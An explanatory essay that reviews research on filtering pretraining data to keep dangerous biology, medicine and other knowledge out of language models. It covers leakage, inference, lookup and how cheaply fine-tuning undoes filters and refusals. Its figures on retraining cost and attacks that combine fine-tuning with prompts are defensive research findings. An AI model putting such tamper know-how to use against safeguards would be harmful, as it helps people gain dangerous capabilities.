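# Can data filtering limit what a model can infer?

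## What it means to withhold a fact from a model

Data filtering is the removal of chosen documents or words from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers use it mainly to keep dangerous or private material out of a model. A knowledge cutoff has a similar effect, since it is the date after which the developer meant nothing to enter the training data. Both rest on the expectation that a model cannot know what it never read. That expectation is reasonable for a stranger's phone number, but less so for the melting point of an alloy or next year's population of France, which someone who has read enough related material can often work out. Researchers disagree about how often language models do this, and about how useful filtering is if they can.

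### How a model gets knowledge from text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token is about 3.5 English characters long, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Tokens don't always follow boundaries that a person would notice. For example, the name DEEPSEEK can split into D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

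The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

A program that predicts the next token can also write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The model picks up facts because they help with prediction, and nobody enters them by hand. For example,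 weights that favour "Paris" after "the capital of France is" predict a geography textbook better than weights that don't.

Models tend to recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo, a model with public training data, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had tighter control because they invented their facts. They wrote 2,048 of them (for instance, a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and mixed paraphrases of each into the pretraining text at chosen rates. Models trained on no statements of the facts scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about them, and accuracy rose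 roughly with the logarithm of the number of statements.

Leaving the fact out works perfectly for Cultramive because no other fact bears on what it sells, which is unusual. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of how efficiently models learn facts, notes that models do not usually learn facts in isolation, and that text about other facts may contain enough information for a right answer, or at least an educated guess.

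Fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn the raw model into an assistant or to specialise it. Both pretraining and fine-tuning change the model's weights. A prompt, which is the text that a user or the software around the model supplies when the model is used, leaves the weights unchanged. It sits in the model's context window, which Anthropic's glossary compares to a working memory. A model can therefore draw on both its weights and its prompt, but filtering the training data affects only the weights.

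### Withholding by date and by subject

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, even if its developer doesn't want one, because data collection has to stop before training ends, and release comes later still. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as that model's training-data cutoff and September 1, 2026 as its release date. The cutoff is a nuisance for most users, and Anthropic warns them in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack information about later events.

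Some researchers withhold facts from a model to measure how well it forecasts. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so they ask about past events and score the answers at once, a method called backtesting. The example in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) is whether some country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model whose training data runs past that quarter may recall the reported outcome, while a model with an earlier cutoff has to reason its way to an answer. Telling the first model to ignore what it learned later does not help much because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably judge whether their own knowledge dates from before or after a given day. A valid test needs a model that was never trained on the later text, and a few groups have trained vintage models, which learn only from text written before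 a historical date.

The announced cutoff date is not quite a guarantee either. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, uses disclosed cutoffs as a working basis but notes that a model's weights may still hold later information. Errors in the other direction are also common. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research in which models' knowledge of many topics stopped well before their stated cutoff, partly because recent web crawls include many old pages.

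Withholding by subject is always deliberate, and the reasons for it are more varied. Some filtering is routine. The developers of the Beam model removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data, and they plan to add filters aimed at individual harms later, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Copyright is another reason. Most of the research, though, concerns the fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. According to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic experimented with removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data because existing methods struggle to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model without damaging its other abilities.

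The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what people ask and block the answers. Nobody can do that for a downloaded copy, and whoever downloads it can fine-tune away the refusals the developer trained into it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text with this threat in mind. They reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to extract knowledge the model had never acquired.

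The usual procedure is to have a classifier, typically a small language model, score every document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and to drop those that score above a threshold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed single tokens from documents that they otherwise kept. Either way, someone has to draw a boundary between the forget domain, which is the subject to be removed, and the retain domain, which is the subjects that should survive intact. Dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm, lies between the two. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely a filter can target the harmful part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments to find out as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

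The two methods also leave different evidence for guessing a missing fact. A date cutoff removes everything written after that date, on all subjects, but keeps evidence of causes that were already under way, so someone would guess from trends. A subject filter keeps text from every year but removes much of the text about one topic. The neighbouring science remains, so someone would work from general principles.

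### Four routes to a missing fact

Suppose a developer has tried to remove every explicit statement of some fact from the training data, and the trained model produces the fact anyway. Apart from a lucky guess, this could have happened in four ways.

The dullest is leakage, meaning that the filter missed some statements and the model learned the fact from those. It doesn't always take many. Rathi and Radford recall the case of GPT-2, an early language model that its makers trained on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a line or two of French, and people could later get basic French out of the model. (Papers on forecasting use "leakage" more loosely, for any path by which later knowledge reaches a forecast.)

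A model might also infer the fact during training. Even if no document states the fact, many documents would be less surprising if it were true, so training, which rewards good prediction, may push the weights towards it. This is usually called out-of-context reasoning, which means using information seen only in training, and not in the prompt, to reach a conclusion that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raised the question by fine-tuning models only on an unnamed city's distances from other places, after which they could often name the city. If this kind of inference works for facts that matter, it is worrying because nobody would see it happen, since the fact never appears in the training data and the model doesn't write out any reasoning.

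Reasoning is easier to observe when it happens while the model is answering. In this case the weights contain the premises but not the conclusion, and the model works out the conclusion when asked, often by writing intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the name letter by letter and got the correct answer, one. That answer need not have been in the training data, because a model can work it out by going through the spelling.

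Last, the model may look the fact up. Many systems can search the web or a database and place what they find in the prompt. When they do, the contents of the training data hardly matter. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the dangerous knowledge in their weights, could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. Restricting a search tool by date only partly helps. *All Leaks Count* points out that web pages often carry unreliable dates, so later material gets through.

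Only inference during training and reasoning while answering count as inference, because in both the model reaches the fact from other information. In leakage and lookup, the model has read a plain statement of the fact. Better filtering fixes leakage, and a developer who controls the search tool can at least restrict lookup, but neither measure stops the model from drawing a conclusion that follows from material the developer meant to keep. A model with a search tool might also look up two harmless premises and derive the withheld fact from them. This is still inference, because the model found no statement of the fact.

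### What the remaining text implies

Filtering withholds a fact F from a model by removing statements of F from the training data. The remaining text, D, may still contain evidence about F. The relevant quantity is therefore P(F | D), the probability that F is true given D.

Bayes' rule says how to calculate it. Start with the odds of F before looking at any evidence. For each independent clue, multiply the odds by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if F is true than if a rival is:

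odds of F given D = starting odds × ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2 × …

Suppose F is one of 1,000 candidates that are equally likely at the start, so the odds that F is the true one are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each clue is ten times as probable if F is true as it is if any other candidate is true.

| Clues left in the data | Odds of F | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
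| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | about 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | about 91% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 999 | 99% |

No single clue comes close to revealing F, and a person reviewing documents one at a time would probably pass all of them. But the probability of F rises sharply as clues are combined, so that F is unlikely given two clues and the obvious answer given four. A filter that removes one of the five clues therefore achieves little here, lowering the probability from 99% to 91%, though removing a second lowers it to about 50%.

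A random ten-digit code has ten billion possible values, so a guess has one chance in ten billion of being right. The code is safe mainly because there are no clues to it. If clues of the same strength existed for the code, ten of them would bring it to even odds, despite the number of possibilities. But a randomly drawn code has no connection with anything else in the world, so each remaining document is as probable under one code as under another. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same however much the model reads.

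Real clues are messier than these. Ten newspapers that reprint one report provide one clue, or little more. Some evidence is misleading and cancels out good evidence. A clue is also useful only with background knowledge. For example, a laboratory measurement is weak evidence about F unless you know the theory that connects the two. Developers usually want to keep that background knowledge.

P(F | D) may understate how well filtering works, because it describes what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the text, and an actual model may fall far short of that. Kalai and colleagues mention the example of an encrypted message, which may fully determine its meaning even though no feasible amount of computing can recover it. Training is also quite poor at transferring knowledge. Gaber and colleagues found that, for a small model trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language helped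 it answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much as reading the fact in the language of the questions. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. If plain statements transfer that badly between languages, we should not assume that a model will combine scattered hints. A model infers a withheld fact only if the information is in the text and the model can extract it. Filtering acts directly on the information, but the ability to extract it comes from everything else the model has learned, and that ability has been growing.

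### Arbitrary, derivable and predictable facts

The number of clues a fact leaves behind depends mostly on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody can determine by rule, from systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the rules of arithmetic without having seen the example. For filtering, it helps to separate out a third kind, facts that follow from existing trends.

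Some facts are arbitrary, such as a code or the name someone chose for a project. Kalai and colleagues formally define the pure case as one in which the answer to each question is drawn at random from a list, independently of the answers to all other questions. Learning other facts of the same kind then doesn't help you infer the withheld one, so P(F | D) stays equal to P(F). Their main example is birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers for every right one. Withholding an arbitrary fact works as well as the filter does, and the only risk in training is leakage. The model may still guess, however. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

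Theorems can be derived, and so can many mechanisms in science and engineering, though less strictly. A theorem follows with certainty from its axioms, so a perfect reasoner could derive it from the axioms alone, and the only difficulty is finding the proof. For a physical mechanism, existing knowledge usually leaves several possibilities open until someone does an experiment. If the filter removed the result of that experiment and nothing like it remains, reasoning may narrow the possibilities without settling the question. Still, people first discovered these theorems and mechanisms without having read them anywhere, which is reason to doubt that removing every statement of a fact is enough to withhold it from a model.

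Scheduled events are the clearest case of facts predictable from trends. A model whose training data ends in June can infer with near certainty that an election due in November took place. The population of France next year is almost as easy to predict. Whether a country will enter a recession is much harder, and even a perfect reasoner may only be able to assign it a probability of 30% or 60% from the remaining text.

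Most subjects that a developer might want to withhold combine facts that a model could infer from other data with facts that it could not. For example, a model could predict that the November election would happen and, depending on the polls, could partly predict the winner, but the last three digits of the vote count are practically arbitrary. A technical procedure can likewise combine a principle that any good textbook implies with settings that somebody found by trial and error and that can't be inferred from other texts. The same filter, applied to the same documents, can therefore withhold one part of a subject but fail to withhold another.

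## The case that filtering works

A developer who filters out a dangerous subject can tolerate a model that knows a few facts about it, as long as the model isn't much help to someone who wants to do harm. Several experiments suggest that filtering works fairly well by that standard. Supporters also prefer filtering because the alternatives have done badly.

Most safety training comes after pretraining, when the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Neither seems to remove much of the knowledge itself. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone such safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. A common explanation is that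 fine-tuning only adds a thin layer over the model's abilities, and a little more fine-tuning removes it. Rathi and Radford conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

Getting past a model's refusals doesn't give someone dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. They would have to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text, computing and some skill. Supporters of filtering claim only that this is much harder than getting past a refusal, not that it is impossible.

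O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering can limit a model's knowledge. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity is a propensity, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise, and they think it "arises only from a small subset of training documents." Much of the case for filtering depends on that premise, because a filter can't remove clues that are spread through textbooks the developer wants to keep.

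### Filtering out biological risk

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages to reduce the computing it needed. First, a program checked each document against a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the pretraining text, passed without further checks. A small language model, fine-tuned partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest by whether they were actually about the unwanted material. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

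They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered data, with the same design and training compute as the others. The strictest filter used only the keyword list and dropped every document it flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version added the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens, when developers typically concentrate their best material, and so kept some harmless science. The filters removed a good deal of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the filter's precision at 44%, meaning that 44% of the documents it flagged belonged in the forget domain. The filter caught 98% of all the documents in that domain.

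The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that shows the model each option separately and counts the one it assigns the highest probability as its answer.

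The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version. On the cleaned-up multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered twin. Filtering had only minor effects on scores in tests of general knowledge, including school and college biology.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about the removed subject, about 305 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. When O'Brien and colleagues continued training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the biological-risk questions did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. The Wikipedia result is also some evidence about inference, since a lot of extra training on general text did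 not enable the filtered models to infer the missing biology.

Filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this weakness, so it complements filtering, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with text supplied in the prompt. They note, however, that a model adds little if it merely repeats dangerous material that a person could easily look up.

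They also concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of that length costs about $50. This assumes that the attacker already has the right text, which may be the harder part. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its documents and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. A collection of the dangerous material itself would presumably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

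### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic published its experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. They report this 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction, which is their headline figure.

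The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, but a model that knows nothing still gets 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. A chance-corrected score counts from that level instead of from zero:

share of the score kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67%

The filter therefore removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points the unfiltered model scored above guessing, or 33%. The loss should be measured against points above guessing because otherwise even a filter that reduced the model to pure guessing would appear to remove only 26% of its knowledge (8.7 of 33.7 points).

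The correction also makes the result less certain, because it divides one small number by another. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. Within those margins, the reduction could be anything from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also wasn't good at these questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that gets most of them right.

Two-thirds of the above-chance score remained after filtering. Some of it may come from documents the filter missed, and some from skill at multiple-choice tests. Some may also come from general chemistry and biology, which Chen and colleagues wanted to keep and on which the filtered model showed no significant drop. They did not try to separate these three sources.

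Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, was the best of their six classifiers, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. It was too expensive to run over all the pretraining text, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged. With this extra check, the filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge, and the model's score even rose slightly. The small classifier did better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to test the classifiers. Anthropic has since expressed doubts about how reliable filtering is.

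### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to know how the effects of filtering change as models grow, so they trained many models, most of them too small to know anything dangerous. They chose medicine as the forget domain because even a small model learns some of it. Biology, the part of the retain domain closest to medicine, was the best check for collateral damage.

Rathi and Radford's main innovation was to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Removing every document that contained French from GPT-2's training data would also have removed a lot of good English. A token filter can cut a French quotation and keep the rest of the page. It has to take context into account, since "virus" is a medical word in one article and a computing word in another. Rathi and Radford used a larger model's internal features to label the medical tokens in a sample of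 documents, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. They then either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker or left them visible to the model but did not train it to predict them.

To compare the two kinds of filter, they trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. At every setting, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than the other filter did for the same reduction in medicine.

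They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On non-medical subjects, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model, except for a slight loss in biology with token filtering. The filtered models' free-form answers were often nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

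Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can recognise and refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model only needs to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material in order to refuse, which takes little medical knowledge. A model that relies on this can't easily make distinctions within the removed subject, such as answering questions about neurology but refusing ones about infectious disease.

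### How much retraining undoes a filter

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, which pushes a trained model's internal representation of medicine towards random noise. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The unlearned model initially showed less medical knowledge than any of the filtered ones, but it recovered almost at once.

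Estimates of how many tokens it takes to undo filtering vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment and found that about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, undid document filtering. The figure was about the same for their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, as for one nine times larger. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens to undo two biology filters, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 305 million.

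The studies probably disagree partly because they measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model could, and a model can get better at that by learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. The studies also differ in their models, their filters and how hard they looked for the most efficient way to retrain. Filtering therefore seems harder to undo than unlearning, but nobody can yet say in general how much retraining it takes to undo filtering.

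Glarou and Jaggi suggest strengthening the filter by using the documents it removes. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step in the opposite direction on removed medical text, so that the model got worse at predicting it. Undoing this in their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, took 2.09 million tokens, which is still a small amount of text but about 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone. The advantage grew with model size, and general abilities suffered little.

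### How to calculate a compute slowdown

The best-known result from Rathi and Radford is that token filtering caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine in their largest model. Document filtering caused one of about 30. These figures come from the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of m tokens it is

loss = −(1/m) × log P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ)

A lower loss means the model assigned the text a higher probability. Loss is useful for evaluating small models because it changes smoothly even when their exam results are still at chance.

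The calculation takes three steps. First, train unfiltered models of several sizes and draw a curve of their loss on medical text against the compute that went into training them. Then train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text. Finally, find the point on the unfiltered curve with the same loss, and divide:

compute slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

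If a filtered model needs 1,000 units of compute to reach the medical loss that an unfiltered model reaches with 10, the slowdown is 100-fold, and filtering has wasted 99% of the filtered model's compute for learning medicine.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models used to fit it. I trust the direction of the result more than the exact number.

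### Filtered models still improve

Measured by the slowdown, filtering was more effective for larger models in these experiments. Larger filtered models still had lower loss on medical text than smaller ones, but their loss fell more slowly with size than that of unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford describe the curves as power laws in training compute, C. The unfiltered loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the filtered loss in proportion to C^(−β), with β smaller than α. A filtered model with compute C therefore matches the loss of an unfiltered model with compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α). If β is above zero, the matching unfiltered compute and the slowdown both grow with C. In the made-up example below, β is half of α.

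| Compute used for the filtered model | Unfiltered compute with the same medical loss | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last filtered model in the table is better at medicine than the first, even though the filter looks a hundred times more effective by that point. That model matches an unfiltered model with a hundred times the compute of the unfiltered model that matched the first filtered one. Someone worried about misuse cares about this increase in what the model can do. A widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models shows a growing advantage over not filtering, but it doesn't show that filtered models are becoming less capable.

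There are three possible explanations for the improvement. First, the filter may have missed some medical text, and larger models learn more from a few examples. Second, larger models are better at English, which lowers their loss on any English text, although Rathi and Radford tried to strip the non-medical tokens out of their test documents. Third, the models may work out some medicine from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford note that some training data improve a capability without containing knowledge of the subject, and their classifier detects only the knowledge. For example, a chapter on statistics might help a model make sense of a clinical trial, and a medical filter wouldn't remove it. A loss curve can't show whether training also lets models piece together specific missing facts, which would be out-of-context reasoning.

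How much a model loses through filtering depends heavily on how much the removed text has in common with the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) shows this with a collection of children's stories sorted by theme. A model trained without stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did 65% of the way through its training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Children's stories share most of their words and plots, so the other themes had taught the model most of what it needed.

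Filtering looks more effective on more specialised subjects. Roland and colleagues also removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, and trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. This confirms the trend Rathi and Radford found, in models up to nearly three times the size of their largest. But 5 billion parameters is still small, and the comparison is again with an unfiltered model.

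### Documents the filter misses

The easiest way to improve filtering is to miss fewer documents. Even the best token classifier that Rathi and Radford trained disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. When they flipped some of its labels at random, the slowdown from filtering shrank quickly, and the first few errors reduced it most. They could compensate for a poor classifier by having it remove anything remotely suspicious. Large enough models then learned the retain domain fairly well from the remaining data, although performance suffered across the board.

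Filtering may get harder as models get larger. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility of a U-shaped curve, in which filtering works better with scale until models can learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

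Shilov and colleagues propose a form of knowledge localization that doesn't require perfect labels. They train the model on everything but steer the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the network, which they can delete afterwards. Documents that are clearly in the forget domain (the subject to be removed) adjust only the weights in this reserved part. For some of the clearly harmless documents, training runs with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other documents, including unidentified forget-domain ones, adjust the whole network.

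Unspotted documents mostly don't spread their contents throughout the network, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, similar documents tend to adjust it most strongly even when nothing forces them to. Shilov and colleagues tested this on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, all of which plain filtering would have treated as normal training text. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. The share that got into the rest of the network also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

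They then tried a more realistic case, removing biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An ordinary filter dropped only the biology articles, while a stricter one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localization removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict one, but used 5% or 6% more compute. It was about as hard to undo as strict filtering. Roland and colleagues built a version with several removable parts, so that a developer could train one model and give only vetted laboratories access to its virology knowledge. When only part of the data was labelled, this version removed far more than filtering did.

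Localization is a good answer to leakage, but I don't see how it could stop inference. A correctly labeled chemistry article still trains the main network, along with anything it implies about biology. Shilov and colleagues are trying to get close to a perfect filter with imperfect labels, and they do not expect their method to beat one.

### What a perfect filter would leave

Even a perfect filter does not guarantee that a model has "nothing to unlock." *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) analyzes this mathematically, assuming that the safe and harmful documents are drawn independently of each other. If training uses only the safe documents, the mutual information between the harmful documents and the finished weights is zero, so the weights cannot be used to learn which harmful documents the developer removed. But the weights may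 still be useful for the harmful task, because safe data can support it too.

Protein language models offer a practical test of how much a model can infer from safe data. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. A biological database records which organism each protein comes from, so filtering didn't require guessing what each example was about, and missed examples should be much less of a problem than with web pages.

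As in the language experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models and barely affected results on other proteins. But the filtered models also improved with size on viral proteins, which they had not been trained on. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones did. With only 31 sets of viral measurements, the true figure could be from 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, the gain must have come largely from training on non-viral proteins, some of which are evolutionary relatives of the viral ones.

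They also removed those relatives and then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone. Its rank correlation on viral proteins, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

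Filtering worked better when the task was to predict viral sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at predicting those families, and training on the remaining families did little to make up for the loss. In the mutation test, filtering worsened predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether a protein holds its shape. This is probably because the same physics keeps every protein in shape, so a model can learn it from non-viral proteins.

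## The case that filtering cannot be relied on

Critics of filtering expect dangerous knowledge to come back through neighbouring subjects, much as the protein models learned about viral proteins from other ones, and to come back more fully as models improve. Their argument has three steps:

1. People once worked out the knowledge that developers now withhold, starting from what they already knew.
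2. Developers leave most of that earlier knowledge in the training data because it is useful.
3. A capable enough model can therefore work out the withheld knowledge again.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The people who made the original discoveries could run experiments as well as read, and a filter may remove the reports of those experiments. The argument therefore depends mainly on a further premise, that the remaining text contains enough evidence to identify the right answer and that models will become good enough to use it.

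That premise is safest in mathematics. It is also fairly safe in software, because a model that can run programs can test its ideas. It is weakest in fields where progress depended on long trial and error with physical materials.

A reader raised the argument with Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, when he announced the paper in 2025. The reader suggested describing a desired effect to the filtered models without naming the subject. A model that knew enough general science might then work out the answer, and the only way to prevent this would be to remove the science or weaken the model's reasoning. The reader admitted that language models had so far been poor at invention. That was fair in 2025, but AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

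Some supporters of filtering accept the argument but still see filtering as a useful temporary measure. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an earlier proposal to keep subjects such as hacking out of advanced models, acknowledges that a model might look up the missing techniques or be capable enough to invent them. Its author expected both abilities to arrive later than other risks from AI, so filtering would give safety researchers more time. Many models can now search the web, so at least the first ability has arrived.

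### Anthropic's doubts

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged filtering's main advantage, that bypassing a model's refusals or stealing its weights wouldn't matter much if the model knew nothing dangerous.

Anthropic had found, however, that removing only the information directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on what its models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but that a sufficient filter would probably have to remove such a broad range of biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less dependable as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic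 had tried to filter that material as well, but had not gained enough assurance against misuse.

Wei did not reject filtering for every subject. Research papers on how to control AI systems, for example, have little to do with chemistry or medicine, so leaving them out might sacrifice much less useful knowledge.

This may be compatible with the positive report that Anthropic published in August 2025, though it looks like a reversal. The model trained by Chen and colleagues kept two-thirds of its above-chance score on dangerous science, and such a model may be almost as much help to someone planning harm as an unfiltered one. Wei's expectation also doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale, since their filtered models still improved as they grew.

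Wei objects that a model can infer filtered information, that it can look the information up, and that filtering makes it worse at legitimate science. Each objection needs different evidence. To test for inference, researchers have to remove every statement of some fact, switch off any search tool and see whether the model still reaches it. The small effects of Anthropic's narrow filter could be due to inference, but documents that the filter missed would produce the same result. To measure the effect of lookup, researchers would give search tools to both a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. If the two then did equally well, the filter would have achieved little, even if neither model could infer anything. The strength of the third objection depends on how much worse the filtered model is at legitimate science, and on how much of that science a developer is willing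 to give up.

In a discussion of Wei's post, one commenter thought filtering was redundant because a model can look things up. Even if a perfect filter left no trace of the dangerous knowledge in the weights, the model could still find it online and reason about it. To stop that, a developer must either train the model not to do it or monitor how people use the model, and a developer who can do either reliably doesn't need the filter.

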